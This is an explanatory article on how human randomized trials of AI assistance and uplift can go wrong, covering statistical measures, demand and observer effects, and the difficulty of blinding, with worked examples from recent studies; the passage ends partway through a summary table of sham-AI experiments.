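# Threats to Validity in Human Studies of AI Assistance and Uplift

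## What does a human uplift study measure, and what can make its answer wrong?

A human uplift study is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI system changes what people can do. In the simplest version, researchers randomly assign people to a treatment arm, which gets the AI, or a control arm, which doesn't, then give everyone the same task and score the results. An experiment with random assignment like this is called a randomized controlled trial, or RCT. Economists run such studies to learn whether AI makes workers more productive, and medical researchers to learn whether chatbots help people recognise an illness. AI developers and governments use them to judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

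In a simple example of this design, *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026) studied 673 final-year IT apprentices in German vocational schools. They randomly gave some of the apprentices a ChatGPT Pro account, while the rest worked without any internet. Everyone did the same baseline task, then three tasks from their trade, one within the curriculum and two deliberately beyond it. Apprentices with AI scored 26 to 44 percentage points higher, which roughly doubled performance. Some of that gain came from AI making apprentices much more likely to submit any answer on the hardest tasks.

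### The effect and its comparison

Those 26 to 44 points are a difference between two conditions, so they depend as much on what the control arm could use as on what the AI arm could use. Brosch and colleagues cut off the control arm's internet because apprentices sit their examinations that way. At work the same apprentices would have a search engine, and the gain over that could well be smaller. The control arm can also use another AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot by an organisation that evaluates AI models, participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), with either the newer model Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This comparison doesn't show how either group would have done with no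 AI.

Uplift is the change in people's performance caused by access to an AI system, relative to a stated alternative. It can be zero or negative. Because the word "uplift" suggests an improvement, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for such trials, uses the neutral term "treatment effect" instead.

Statisticians define the effect of AI on one person's result as Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is the result the person would get on a task with AI, and Y(0) is the result the same person would get on the same task, at the same moment, without it. Only one of the two can ever be observed. Once an apprentice has solved a network problem with ChatGPT, nobody can learn how that apprentice would have done alone, because any second attempt comes from someone who has already seen the problem. *Interpretable and Validatable Uplift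 Modeling* (Wilson, 2026) starts from the same obstacle: statistical models can predict effects for individuals, but nobody can observe those effects to check the predictions.

Random assignment gets round this for averages. Since only chance decides who goes where, the arms resemble each other on average in skill, motivation and everything else, measured or not. The treatment arm's mean score therefore estimates the average Y(1) for the whole group, and the control arm's mean the average Y(0):

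average effect = E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

where E stands for the average over people. The step relies on two conditions that are easy to overlook. One person's assignment must not change another person's result, and "access to AI" must mean the same thing for everyone who gets it.

An average can also hide people or tasks for which the AI does harm. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) gave 68 students three written cases. The 34 students with access to ChatGPT-4o did far better overall than those without it, but consulting the model made their results worse on one case, a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis. The share who diagnosed her correctly fell from 73.5% before consulting the model to 52.9% afterwards, because it usually proposed the juvenile form of the disease and many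 students accepted that diagnosis.

### One result, several headlines

Suppose 17 of 100 people complete a task with AI and 5 of 100 complete it without. There are three common ways to report this.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in success rates | 17% − 5% | 12 percentage points |
| Risk ratio | 17% ÷ 5% | 3.4 |
| Odds ratio | (17 ÷ 83) ÷ (5 ÷ 95) | 3.9 |

The risk ratio compares the shares of people who succeed. The odds ratio compares successes per failure, and it always lies further from 1 than the risk ratio does. The two are close when success is rare but can differ widely when it is common. In the trial by Roemer and colleagues, students named the right diagnosis in 77.5% of cases with the model and 32.4% without it. That is a gain of 45 points and a risk ratio of 2.4, but the abstract gives an odds ratio of 7.0 (after statistical adjustment). Reading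 this as "seven times as likely" overstates the effect about threefold.

Ratios are also hard to interpret when unassisted performance is at or near zero. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose the ratio of assisted to unassisted performance as the main measure for dangerous tasks, because it has no units and allows comparison between tasks scored in different ways. If nobody succeeds unaided, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a warning that the AI has made possible something that was impossible before. That interpretation needs care when the sample is small. On one of the three rheumatology cases, 29 of 34 students with the model found the right diagnosis and none of the 34 controls did, so the ratio is infinite, though doctors diagnose the disease without AI. Zero out of 34 doesn't establish that unaided students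 can't do it either, since a group of that size with a true success rate of 8% would still score zero about one time in seventeen. Reporting the two raw success rates avoids most of these problems, because readers can then calculate whichever measure they need.

Besides choosing a measure, researchers must define the estimand, the exact quantity the study tries to estimate. It specifies which effect is being estimated, of which system, on whom, at which task and when. The effect of being offered AI and the effect of using it are different estimands. Suppose only 60 of the 100 people in the treatment arm ever open the tool. If the offer alone does nothing for the other 40, and no control uses AI, the whole 12-point gain comes from those 60, and the effect among users is 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20 points. An employer who wants to know what buying licences would achieve needs the 12-point effect. Someone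 worried about a determined misuser, who will certainly open the tool, is better served by the 20-point effect, or by a study of people who resemble that misuser.

### Room for chance

The counts would differ if the same experiment were run on 200 other people. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated from the data by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of many repetitions of the study. If 17 of 100 people succeed with AI and 5 of 100 succeed without it, the interval runs from about 3.5 to 20.5 percentage points for the difference, and from about 1.3 to 8.9 for the risk ratio. The data are therefore compatible with the AI raising the chance of success by anything from about a third to nearly ninefold.

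Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if that effect exists. A study usually counts as detecting an effect if chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed less than 5% of the time. If the true success rates are 17% and 5%, a trial with 100 people per arm has a power of about 78%, so it misses the effect more than one time in five. Vaccaro and colleagues want power of at least 95% in studies of misuse, because they consider overlooking a dangerous model worse than raising a false alarm. Reaching 95% in this example would take about 174 people per arm.

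*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which grew out of a pilot of a laboratory protocol, calls uplift "not well defined" and recommends that researchers describe in detail how AI changes what people do instead of running formal hypothesis tests. It argues that nobody currently uses these studies to make a single yes-or-no decision. This seems like good advice for a pilot, especially that one, where volunteers without AI mostly completed the protocol and left little for AI to improve. The advice is less convincing when a developer cites a finding of no difference as reassurance. That is a statistical inference even if nobody planned to make one, and its reliability depends on the study's statistical power.

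### Errors that a larger sample does not cure

Adding participants narrows the confidence interval but doesn't correct a biased comparison or a badly chosen task. The usual classification of such faults comes from a 2002 textbook by Shadish, Cook and Campbell, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* adapts it to AI. The classification separates four kinds of validity, according to which part of a claim would fail.

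Statistical-conclusion validity concerns whether the data support the claimed effect. Low statistical power threatens it, and so does running many tests. A team that measures twelve outcomes in each of four subgroups runs 48 tests, and at the 5% significance threshold it should expect two or three false positives if the AI has no effect.

Internal validity is whether access to the AI caused the difference observed within the study. In the rheumatology trial, students in the treatment arm first answered each case without the model and then answered again with it, whereas controls answered once. The 45-point gap therefore includes any benefit from a second look at the case as well as the help from the model. The second look probably explains little of the gap, since 85% of the treatment arm solved the case that no control solved, but its share can't be measured with this design.

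Construct validity is the extent to which a study's tasks and measures represent what it claims to be about. For example, better mathematics scores with AI may not mean that AI improves people's own mathematical skill. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, measured performance both with AI and after it was removed. They randomly assigned some of their 354 participants to solve twelve fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, then took the AI away without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Those who had worked with AI solved 57% of these, compared with 73% for the controls. A second experiment, with 667 people, added an ability test beforehand and a matching sidebar for the controls, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. Across the whole series, Liu and colleagues report that AI raised performance while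 people had it. The assisted score is a good measure of what a person and an AI produce together, but using it to measure the person's own skill would suggest an improvement when unassisted performance was worse.

External validity is whether an effect holds for other people, tasks, systems and times. Time is a particular problem in AI studies. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed transcripts from a 2025 biology trial that had found little benefit. They found that the models had often given wrong advice and that newer models gave better advice. The trial's result may have been correct when it was run but still mislead a reader in late 2026.

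Strength in one of these areas does not make up for weakness in another. A study with flawless randomization but the wrong outcome measure gives a trustworthy estimate of a different effect from the one researchers wanted to know.

### The model, its users, and its users after practice

Much confusion about uplift comes from conflating what a model can do, what today's users achieve with it, and what users will achieve once the model has been out for a while and they have had practice. The gap between the first two can be large. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, on ten medical scenarios. Given the full text, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Then 1,298 members of the British public worked through the same scenarios, some with one of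 the models and others, the controls, with whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web search. People with a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the controls had 1.76 times their odds of doing so. Neither group was measurably better at choosing what to do next, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that the user's opening message was incomplete in 16 of them. Even when the right condition came up, users often left it out of their final answer.

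The rheumatology students, by contrast, scored higher using the model than it did alone, 77.5% to 71.6%. They knew some medicine, which must have helped. But Roemer and colleagues had also given them a ready-made prompt, told them to paste in the complete case, and made them repeat the step if anything was missing. The trial therefore supplied part of the skill that an experienced user would bring, so its result falls somewhere between what ordinary users achieve today and what practised users would achieve. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that every study test the AI alone as well as people with and without it. Without that third condition, researchers can't tell whether a disappointing result reflects the model or the way people used it.

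How much help to give participants depends on which of these quantities decision-makers need. Researchers interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, often found that participants in treatment arms used the AI less than expected. Most of them thought that a safety test of the greatest possible capability should use participants who have been trained or already know the tools. The same training would make an estimate of what the public will do with a chatbot next week inaccurate.

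Performance after practice is the hardest to measure, since the practice has not happened yet. But release decisions often depend on it, because people learn to exploit a model while it remains in use.

### What people who run these studies report

One of the researchers in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) raised this last distinction as a complaint, and wanted studies to state whether they measure how good people are with AI now or how good they will be some years after a launch. The paper, first released as a working paper in March 2026, draws on interviews with 16 practitioners about 16 studies of language models. The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and lasted 30 to 70 minutes each. Fifteen of the studies were randomized trials, six dealt mainly with biology, and seven tried in some way to assess worst-case misuse. They ranged from fewer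 than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

The team identified nine challenges from the transcripts. For each one, they judged which form of validity it mainly threatens, excluding statistical validity, and how much it stems from the peculiarities of language models.

| Challenge | What goes wrong | Validity at risk | Specific to language models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The task covers only some routes to the outcome | Construct | Familiar problem, made worse |
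| Control conditions | AI sits inside everyday tools, so no comparison is obvious | Construct | Familiar, but usual remedies fall short |
| Recruitment | The people of interest are rare, expensive or out of reach | External | Familiar problem, made worse |
| AI literacy | Skill with AI varies between people and keeps changing | Internal, external | Familiar, but usual remedies fall short |
| Intervention fidelity | The model changes during the study | Construct, internal | Specific |
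| Interference | Controls use AI, or pick things up from people who do | Internal | Familiar, but usual remedies fall short |
| Expectancy effects | Participants know they have AI and act on what they expect of it | Internal, external | Familiar, but usual remedies fall short |
| Documentation | Secrecy keeps methods and results out of print | External | Familiar problem, made worse |
| Interpretation | Readers stretch a result to other models and later years | External | Familiar problem, made worse |

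Only intervention fidelity received the top rating. A drug's composition stays the same throughout a trial, but a provider can change a model overnight without notice. One interviewee preparing a cybersecurity study saw a public model start refusing requests it had previously handled. If such an update reaches every participant at once, the comparison between the arms may still be valid, but it does not measure the effect of any particular version of the model. If participants have different versions at the same time, they are not all receiving the same treatment. This violates the condition that justifies simply subtracting one arm's average from the other's.

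The interviews are valuable mainly because they cover work that outsiders can't read: three of the 16 studies will probably never be published. But they are a limited survey of the field. Paskov and colleagues used snowball sampling, starting with researchers who had published studies and asking each contact for further names. Of the 53 people they approached, 16 agreed. Fourteen of those 16 experts worked at American institutions, and only one worked at an AI company, even though companies run many of the studies that bear on the release of models. The ratings in the table are the team's own judgement, and the team says so.

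They left out statistical-conclusion validity because the practitioners' difficulties were in defining effects and generalizing from them. The sample sizes suggest that it belongs on the list. If the median study's 110 participants were split evenly between two arms, and the true success rates were 17% with AI and 5% without, the study would have only slightly more than a 50% chance of detecting that more than threefold difference.

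## Do participants behave as they think the researchers want?

Participants in an experiment usually wonder what it is for, and in 1962 the psychologist Martin Orne argued that their guesses can spoil the result. As Mummolo and Peterson (2018) summarise his reasoning in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, participants want to be "good subjects", so they work out the expected behaviour from the recruitment notice, the researchers' manner and the study materials, and then produce it. Orne called these cues demand characteristics. A demand effect is the resulting change in behaviour.

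Participants in an uplift study who receive a chatbot account and a set of hard tasks can easily guess that the researchers want to know whether the chatbot helps. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the example of participants with AI who try harder because they think they are supposed to outperform the control group. Researchers would then attribute to the AI an improvement that came from extra effort.

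In 2010, the economist Daniel Zizzo distinguished between cognitive and social demand. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) draws on his work and traces demand effects to participants' inferences about appropriate behaviour and to perceived pressure from the experimenter. A participant who opens the chatbot for every question because two pages of the instructions are about it is responding to a cognitive cue. A participant who praises the chatbot to the person who built it is probably responding to social pressure.

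Random assignment doesn't remove this bias, because the assignment itself gives people a clue about what the researchers want. In the model of de Quidt and colleagues, the difference that researchers observe has three parts:

observed difference = true effect + D(treatment) − D(control)

D is how much the wish to please shifts the average result in an arm. If both arms shift equally, the two D terms cancel. But if eagerness adds 3 points in the treatment arm, and controls score 1 point lower because they think they are meant to do badly, a true effect of 8 points looks like 12.

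### Being watched, giving up and trying harder

People may also change their behaviour because someone is watching, whatever the watcher hopes to see. This is called the Hawthorne effect, after a factory near Chicago where researchers studied workers' productivity between the wars. The effect has no fixed direction. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026) cites a systematic review of 19 studies that found no single observer effect. In laboratory biology, researchers must observe participants directly to collect data and keep them safe, as *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* points out.

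If being observed makes participants in both arms work a little harder, the comparison between the arms may still be valid. Observation is more of a problem if it changes how people use the AI. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) tested this with 220 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies. They sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, and after each answer they saw an AI's recommendation and could switch to it. Everyone knew that a researcher would tell them in a short video call afterward whether they had won a bonus. Half also knew that the researcher would review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare it with the average.

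Expecting that review reduced switching by 4.5 percentage points, about a tenth, and accuracy by 2.7 points. The bonus depended only on a correct answer, so people gave up some chance of earning it to avoid looking dependent on the AI. A trial in which staff visibly log every query could underestimate uplift for the same reason. But Almog's instructions didn't hint at which result he wanted, so this is better evidence that people change their behavior when observed than that they try to give researchers the result they want.

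Tabach's own experiment is much smaller. He gave 21 people a chatbot for writing opinion pieces and warned roughly half of them that detection software would scan the text. Both groups copied heavily from the chatbot, with average overlap scores of 0.953 for the warned writers and 0.978 for the others on a scale from 0 to 1. Judges picked the warned writer's text as the human one in 54% of 1,999 comparisons. The comparisons all draw on the same 41 texts, but Tabach's significance test treats them as independent, so its small p-value overstates the strength of the evidence.

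Control participants can also react to their assignment, whether or not they care about the researchers' hypothesis. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists two opposite reactions. In "resentful demoralization," controls who know others have AI lose heart and put in less work. In "compensatory rivalry," they work harder to prove they can keep up.

It can be hard to tell such a reaction from real uplift. In the trial by Brosch and colleagues, the control participants who handed in nothing on the hardest tasks may have had no answer. But some may have seen little point in attempting a task beyond their curriculum without the internet, even though they would have persisted with it at work. In that case, part of the measured gain came from the trial's conditions.

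| Reaction | Measured uplift |
|---|---|
| Treatment arm tries harder to show that the AI works | Too high |
| Treatment arm uses the AI less because someone will see | Too low if the AI's help is good |
| Treatment arm sets out to show that the AI is useless | Too low |
| Controls lose heart | Too high |
| Controls try to match the treatment arm | Too low |
| Both arms gain equally from being watched | About right, unless scores reach a limit |

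Several of these can happen in one trial, and the final score won't separate them.

### Putting limits on a demand effect

Nobody can observe what participants would have done without any thought of the researchers. De Quidt and colleagues therefore create a demand effect on purpose, one that they believe is stronger than any the study already contains. The method has four steps:

1. In each arm, researchers tell a random group of participants that they expect a high result, and tell another random group that they expect a low one.
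2. They average the results of each group. If the messages outweigh the study's own cues, the average without any demand lies between the "high" group and the "low" group.
3. For the smallest plausible effect, they subtract the controls who heard "high" from the treated participants who heard "low".
4. For the largest plausible effect, they subtract the controls who heard "low" from the treated participants who heard "high".

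The messages come in two strengths. In a weak message, the researchers tell participants that they expect people who see these instructions to, for example, invest more than they normally would. This is not a lie, because the researchers do expect that of people who have just read the message. In a strong message, which begins "You will do us a favor", the researchers directly ask for the higher or lower result.

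De Quidt and colleagues ran seven online experiments with about 19,000 people, covering 11 standard tasks. Participants shared money with a stranger, made risky investments, had chances to lie for profit, or pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes. With weak messages, the gap between the "high" and "low" groups averaged 0.13 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual results spread around their average). The gap was close to zero for unpaid key-pressing and reached 0.29 when people decided how much money to return to a partner who had trusted them. With strong messages, the gap averaged 0.6, ranging from 0.23 to 1.06.

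They also used the messages to bound a treatment effect, which was how much more people pressed keys when paid a cent per 100 points. The bounds were 0.67 and 0.75 standard deviations with the weak messages, and 0.23 and 1.21 with the strong ones. Even the wider range excludes zero, so a wish to please can't explain the finding that pay increases effort.

The same calculation could give a less reassuring result in a hypothetical uplift trial. Suppose graders score laboratory plans from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 20. The treatment arm averages 62 and the control arm 54, an uplift of 8 points. The researchers then add messages, and people in the trial respond about as strongly as participants did in those 11 tasks.

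| Message | Treatment arm | Control arm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 54 |
| Weak, low result expected | 60 | 53 |
| Weak, high result expected | 63 | 55 |
| Strong, low result requested | 55 | 48 |
| Strong, high result requested | 67 | 60 |

With the weak messages, the lower bound on the uplift is 60 − 55 = 5 points and the upper bound is 63 − 53 = 10. With the strong messages, the bounds are 55 − 60 = −5 and 67 − 48 = 19. Only the weak-message bounds exclude zero, so the uplift passes the weak test but fails the strong one. As a rule of thumb, the bounds exclude zero only if the uplift is larger than the average gap between the "high" and "low" groups, which is about 0.13 standard deviations for weak messages and 0.6 for strong ones. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests planning for effects of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when researchers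 have no better benchmark. By this rule, effects of that size would also pass the weak test and fail the strong one.

De Quidt and colleagues think weak messages are enough for most studies, but their own check leaves some doubt. They looked at five earlier experiments on sharing money in which researchers had varied the participants' anonymity or, in Sierra Leone, the presence of a white foreigner. Those changes reduced giving by about 21% on average, compared with 17% for the weak messages and 42% for the strong ones. The weak messages were therefore about as powerful as some ordinary features of an experiment, but the method works only if they are at least as powerful as all of those features together.

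This method also requires many participants. Adding even just the weak messages turns two groups into six, counting the participants who hear no message. A study of the median size that Paskov and colleagues found would then have only about 18 people per group. In the invented trial, the difference between two groups of that size would have a margin of error of around 13 points, far too wide to detect shifts of 2 or 3. De Quidt and colleagues got similar results with fewer participants by having the same people repeat a task at the end with a message added. Uplift studies can't easily do the same, because someone who has already solved a problem can't attempt it afresh, so researchers would need a second task of equal difficulty.

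### Does the reassuring evidence apply to AI?

Most attempts to provoke demand effects have had little success. Mummolo and Peterson repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 online respondents and told some of them the hypothesis in advance, for instance that people prefer news from an outlet friendly to their party. This did not change the treatment effects. They then offered some people 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, the bonus increased the effect in one experiment by 14 percentage points, but it had no detectable influence on respondents from a survey company. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* also reports no response to explicit cues among 2,254 people.

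Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, considered a dishonest researcher who gives strong messages in opposite directions to the two sides of a comparison. These messages didn't eliminate or reverse any of the three well-known effects they tested. In a June 2026 review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson conclude that the likely impact of demand effects is limited and that good design is normally enough to address them.

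This evidence comes mostly from short surveys and games for small sums. It may not carry over fully to studies of AI assistance, partly because people often pay little attention to short surveys. Without any help, only 33% of Mummolo and Peterson's respondents could pick the hypothesis from a list, and in their first survey, stating it explicitly raised the share of correct guesses by just 14 to 19 percentage points. Many people apparently skipped the sentence that was supposed to influence them. Such inattention makes respondents to a brief survey less likely to act on what the researchers want, but someone who spends days working with a chatbot, or watching others get one, will know what the study is about.

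Field experiments can also differ from the bounding experiments in the stakes and in participants' contact with the researchers. A World Bank blog post notes that participants in the bounding experiments never met the researchers, played for trivial amounts and had no future dealings to worry about. Field experiments can involve life-changing sums and repeated visits, and the post mentions a business grant programme in which firms that received support over-reported their number of employees to the government. An employee in a workplace AI trial may similarly suspect that their answers will affect whether the company keeps the software or whether they keep their job.

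Such an employee has personal reasons to want a particular result, and the bounding method doesn't cover those. Its messages change what participants believe the researchers want, which may have no effect on an illustrator who hopes the AI fails or an enthusiast who hopes it succeeds. The method also doesn't work if many participants do the opposite of what the researchers request. Only about 5% did so when de Quidt and colleagues tested individuals with strong messages, but those participants were dividing or investing small amounts of money, and probably few cared about the study's result. The share might well be higher among people with strong views on AI.

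Winichakul and colleagues found one failure, which is relevant to safety testing. In their larger online samples, strong messages asking participants for opposite behaviour as a favour produced an apparent effect where the researchers expected none. The true uplift in a misuse trial may also be close to zero. Eager participants with AI and discouraged controls could then make a harmless model look dangerous, while determined controls could hide a small real effect. Opposing requests for a favour are an extreme case, though, and no sensible trial would include them.

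*Experimenter Demand Effects*, an earlier review by Vesterlund, suggests that demand effects look rare partly because experimental economists already design their studies to guard against them. Studies of AI assistance can't always use those designs. Direct measurements would settle much of this, but they are scarce in human-AI research. Almog's experiment comes closest, but it measures the fear of looking bad. Until an uplift trial includes bounding messages, a reasonable guess is that demand can't account for an effect as large as the apprentices' doubled scores but could account for a good part of a small one.

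### Which results are most exposed

The risk depends largely on how easily participants can change the outcome at will. Self-reports are the easiest to change, because giving a more favorable answer takes no effort. People may overstate their satisfaction with AI to seem modern, or understate their use of it for fear of seeming dependent. Almog cites a 2025 study by Ling and Imas that found such under-reporting of AI use. The same pressures can distort participants' estimates of the time they saved, so logged times are safer.

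Participants' beliefs about what the researchers want can also affect whether they use the tool, as Almog's participants showed, and how much effort they make. In the key-pressing task, strong messages changed the effort of unpaid participants about 3.5 times as much as that of participants who earned money for each point.

Objective tests of skill are harder for participants to influence, because someone who wants to please the researchers still can't supply a step in a laboratory protocol that they don't know. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), a sham-AI experiment, people who wrongly believed that an AI was assisting them expected to do better at a pointing task but did not. Participants can easily do worse, however, by stopping early or leaving answers blank. On a hard test, loss of motivation in the control group is therefore a bigger worry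 than enthusiasm in the treatment group.

Whether pressure to please the researchers is a source of error depends on the estimand. De Quidt and colleagues note that an employer's wishes may be part of the situation researchers want to study. If a company will press its staff to use AI after buying it, a trial with similar pressure gives a more realistic forecast. Someone who plans to misuse a model at home has no researcher to please, so the same pressure would distort an estimate of how much the model helps them.

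### What researchers can do

Paying for accuracy gives people a reason to do their best whichever result they think the researchers want. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that incentives may have "a dramatic effect" on performance in uplift tasks. But they do not reliably prevent demand effects. Almog's participants used the AI less despite a bonus for correct answers, and de Quidt and colleagues found that real money made little difference to demand effects in their games. Research on AI offers little guidance. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reviewed 97 papers on human-AI decision-making and found that only 12 discussed how incentives had affected the results, while the few experiments that varied incentives had conflicting findings. The payment rule matters as well as the amount. A prize for the best scores overall would give controls reason to think they had probably lost already, so ranking each arm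 separately makes more sense.

Researchers can hide which result they would like, even though they can't hide the AI from people who are using it. Tabach told his volunteers that he was studying how people use AI writing tools, which was true but broader than his real question. The same staff should read the same script to both arms, without promoting the model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends giving the control group a placeholder interface with the same layout but no AI, much like the matching sidebar in the second experiment by Liu and colleagues. It also recommends, for fairness, offering the control group the AI after the study. That promise might also reduce resentment, but it may not be enough for everyone, and some software developers now avoid the no-AI condition.

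The same guidelines call for logs of active time, idle time, revisions and queries to the AI. These logs can show, for example, whether controls stopped after ten minutes while the treatment arm worked for an hour. The guidelines also suggest reporting results with and without an adjustment for time. The adjusted results may understate AI's effect, because part of that effect may be to help people persist.

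Finally, researchers can ask participants what they thought the study was about. Tabach put this question last so that it couldn't influence the other answers. He had planned to filter the data if anyone guessed his purpose, but nobody did. Such filtering seems a mistake in a trial, because the arm people are in can affect what they guess, and dropping those who guessed correctly would leave two groups that are no longer comparable. Mummolo and Peterson avoided the problem by using people's guesses about one experiment to sort them for the next. Researchers running an uplift study with a single task can't do that, but they can ask people before assignment what they think of AI and which result they hope for, then compare the measured uplift among enthusiasts and sceptics.

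## Can a study of AI assistance be blinded, and how much do expectations matter?

Some participants perform differently because they believe an AI is helping them, even if they don't care what the researchers hope to find. This is an expectancy effect, and the placebo effect in medicine is a familiar example. Expectancy effects can be large. *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) cites a trial in which patients took the drug escitalopram, and those who believed it was a placebo responded less than a third as often as those who knew what they were taking.

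Drug trials deal with this problem by blinding, or keeping people from knowing who is in which arm. Blinded participants have the same expectations in both arms. Blinded graders can't favour one arm, and blinded analysts can't pick the calculation that gives the result they want. In a study of AI assistance, analysts are easy to blind, because they can write and test their code on data labelled only "A" and "B". Graders are harder to blind, and participants usually know which arm they are in.

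### Why a chatbot is hard to hide

Participants are hard to blind because they have to ask a chatbot for help, read the reply and decide what to do with it. To hide the assignment, researchers would have to give the control arm a fake chatbot that seems real but doesn't help. Controls would soon notice if it produced nonsense. Plausible but wrong answers would make their work worse, so the fake chatbot wouldn't be an inert placebo. If its answers were any good, the controls would be getting the treatment.

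Studies of narrower kinds of AI can be blinded. *Effect of a deep-learning computer-aided detection system on adenoma detection during colonoscopy* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) tested software that raises an alert when it detects a possible growth in the bowel. The study randomly assigned patients to the real system or a sham one. The alerts appeared on a second monitor that only an observer could see, and the observer reported them to the doctor. Neither the doctor nor the patient knew which system was running. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 34% of 484 patients with the real system and 28% of 478 with the sham.

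This worked because an alert is a brief signal that another person can pass on, and because false alarms are a normal part of the job. But it meant that the trial measured the software together with an observer whom most clinics wouldn't employ. It's hard to imagine an equivalent for a chatbot. If someone else typed the participant's questions and read out the replies, that would change what was being studied, and the participant would still notice how good the replies were.

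### Telling people they have AI when they don't

Researchers can't easily give people AI help without their knowledge, but they can tell people that an AI is helping when none is. Any difference from a control condition then comes from that belief, or from whatever else the announcement prompts people to do.

Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, ran two such experiments with word puzzles, in which people had 45 seconds to unscramble each word. They recruited 369 people for the first and analysed 255, excluding the others mostly for misunderstanding the instructions. They told one group that a system would adjust the difficulty based on their errors. They told another that an AI would read their heart rate and emotions through the webcam and choose puzzles to suit them. They told the controls that nothing would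 adapt. In fact, everyone got the same 20 puzzles in random order.

Only the error-based description clearly raised expectations, and neither description significantly changed the share of puzzles people solved. The second experiment recruited 100 people and analysed data from 75 of them. Each person did 40 puzzles with the supposed webcam AI and 40 without it. They expected to solve about three more with the AI, and afterwards they thought they had done better with it, but their scores with and without it were almost identical.

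Kosch and colleagues also found that people who expected more from the AI tended to gain more, with a correlation of 0.28 in the second experiment. They see this as partial support for an effect on performance, but the support is weak because the experiment randomly assigned the description, not the strength of people's beliefs. Practice, for example, could raise both a person's estimate and their score in whichever round came second.

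Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, tried to lower expectations as well as raise them. They tested 66 people and analysed data from 64. In each of 400 trials, a letter flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second, and participants chose which of two letters it had been. Half the trials used an "active" AI that supposedly set the pace by measuring stress through electrodes on participants' fingers, and in the other half the AI was "inactive". Some participants had read that the system was reliable and had improved performance, while others had read that it was unreliable and risky and had made people perform worse.

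The negative description made no detectable difference to how well people expected to do. Both groups thought they would do better with the AI. Kloft and colleagues then gave the negative description to 95 people online and required about half of them to pass a comprehension check. Those who had to pass the check no longer expected more correct answers with the AI, though they still expected to be somewhat faster and to do better overall. So some of the optimism seems to come from not reading the description properly, but some remains even when people understand the description.

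Unlike the puzzle solvers, these participants performed slightly better when told the AI was on. They were 7 milliseconds faster and 0.7 percentage points more accurate. Kloft and colleagues fitted a model that treats a decision as the gathering of noisy evidence up to a threshold. It suggested that people gathered evidence faster with the sham AI and needed slightly more of it before answering. If belief caused the gain, it should have been smaller among people who said afterwards that they hadn't believed in the system, but it wasn't. The word "active" on the screen may have prompted everyone to try a little harder, which would make the gain a demand effect.

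The third study is *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*. "AI washing" is marketing that exaggerates how much AI a product contains, and the study used an ordinary office mouse. Its 28 participants clicked back and forth between targets with the plain mouse, with a mouse that supposedly used AI to predict their movements, and with one that supposedly also read signals from their body. The task rests on Fitts' law, which relates the time a movement takes to its difficulty:

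difficulty in bits = log₂(2 × distance ÷ target width)

Throughput (a score that combines speed and accuracy), error rates, and ratings of workload and usability did not differ reliably between the three conditions. But in interviews, participants called the "predictive" mouse smoother and faster, and none of them suspected a deception.

| Experiment | People analysed | Expected with sham AI and without | Achieved with sham AI and without |
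|---|---|---|---|
| Kosch and colleagues, first | 255 | Clearly higher for one of two descriptions | 71.1% (errors) and 67.6% (webcam) of puzzles solved; 70.6% without |
| Kosch and colleagues, second | 75 | 24.4 of 40 puzzles; 21.1 without | 61.2% solved; 60.8% without |
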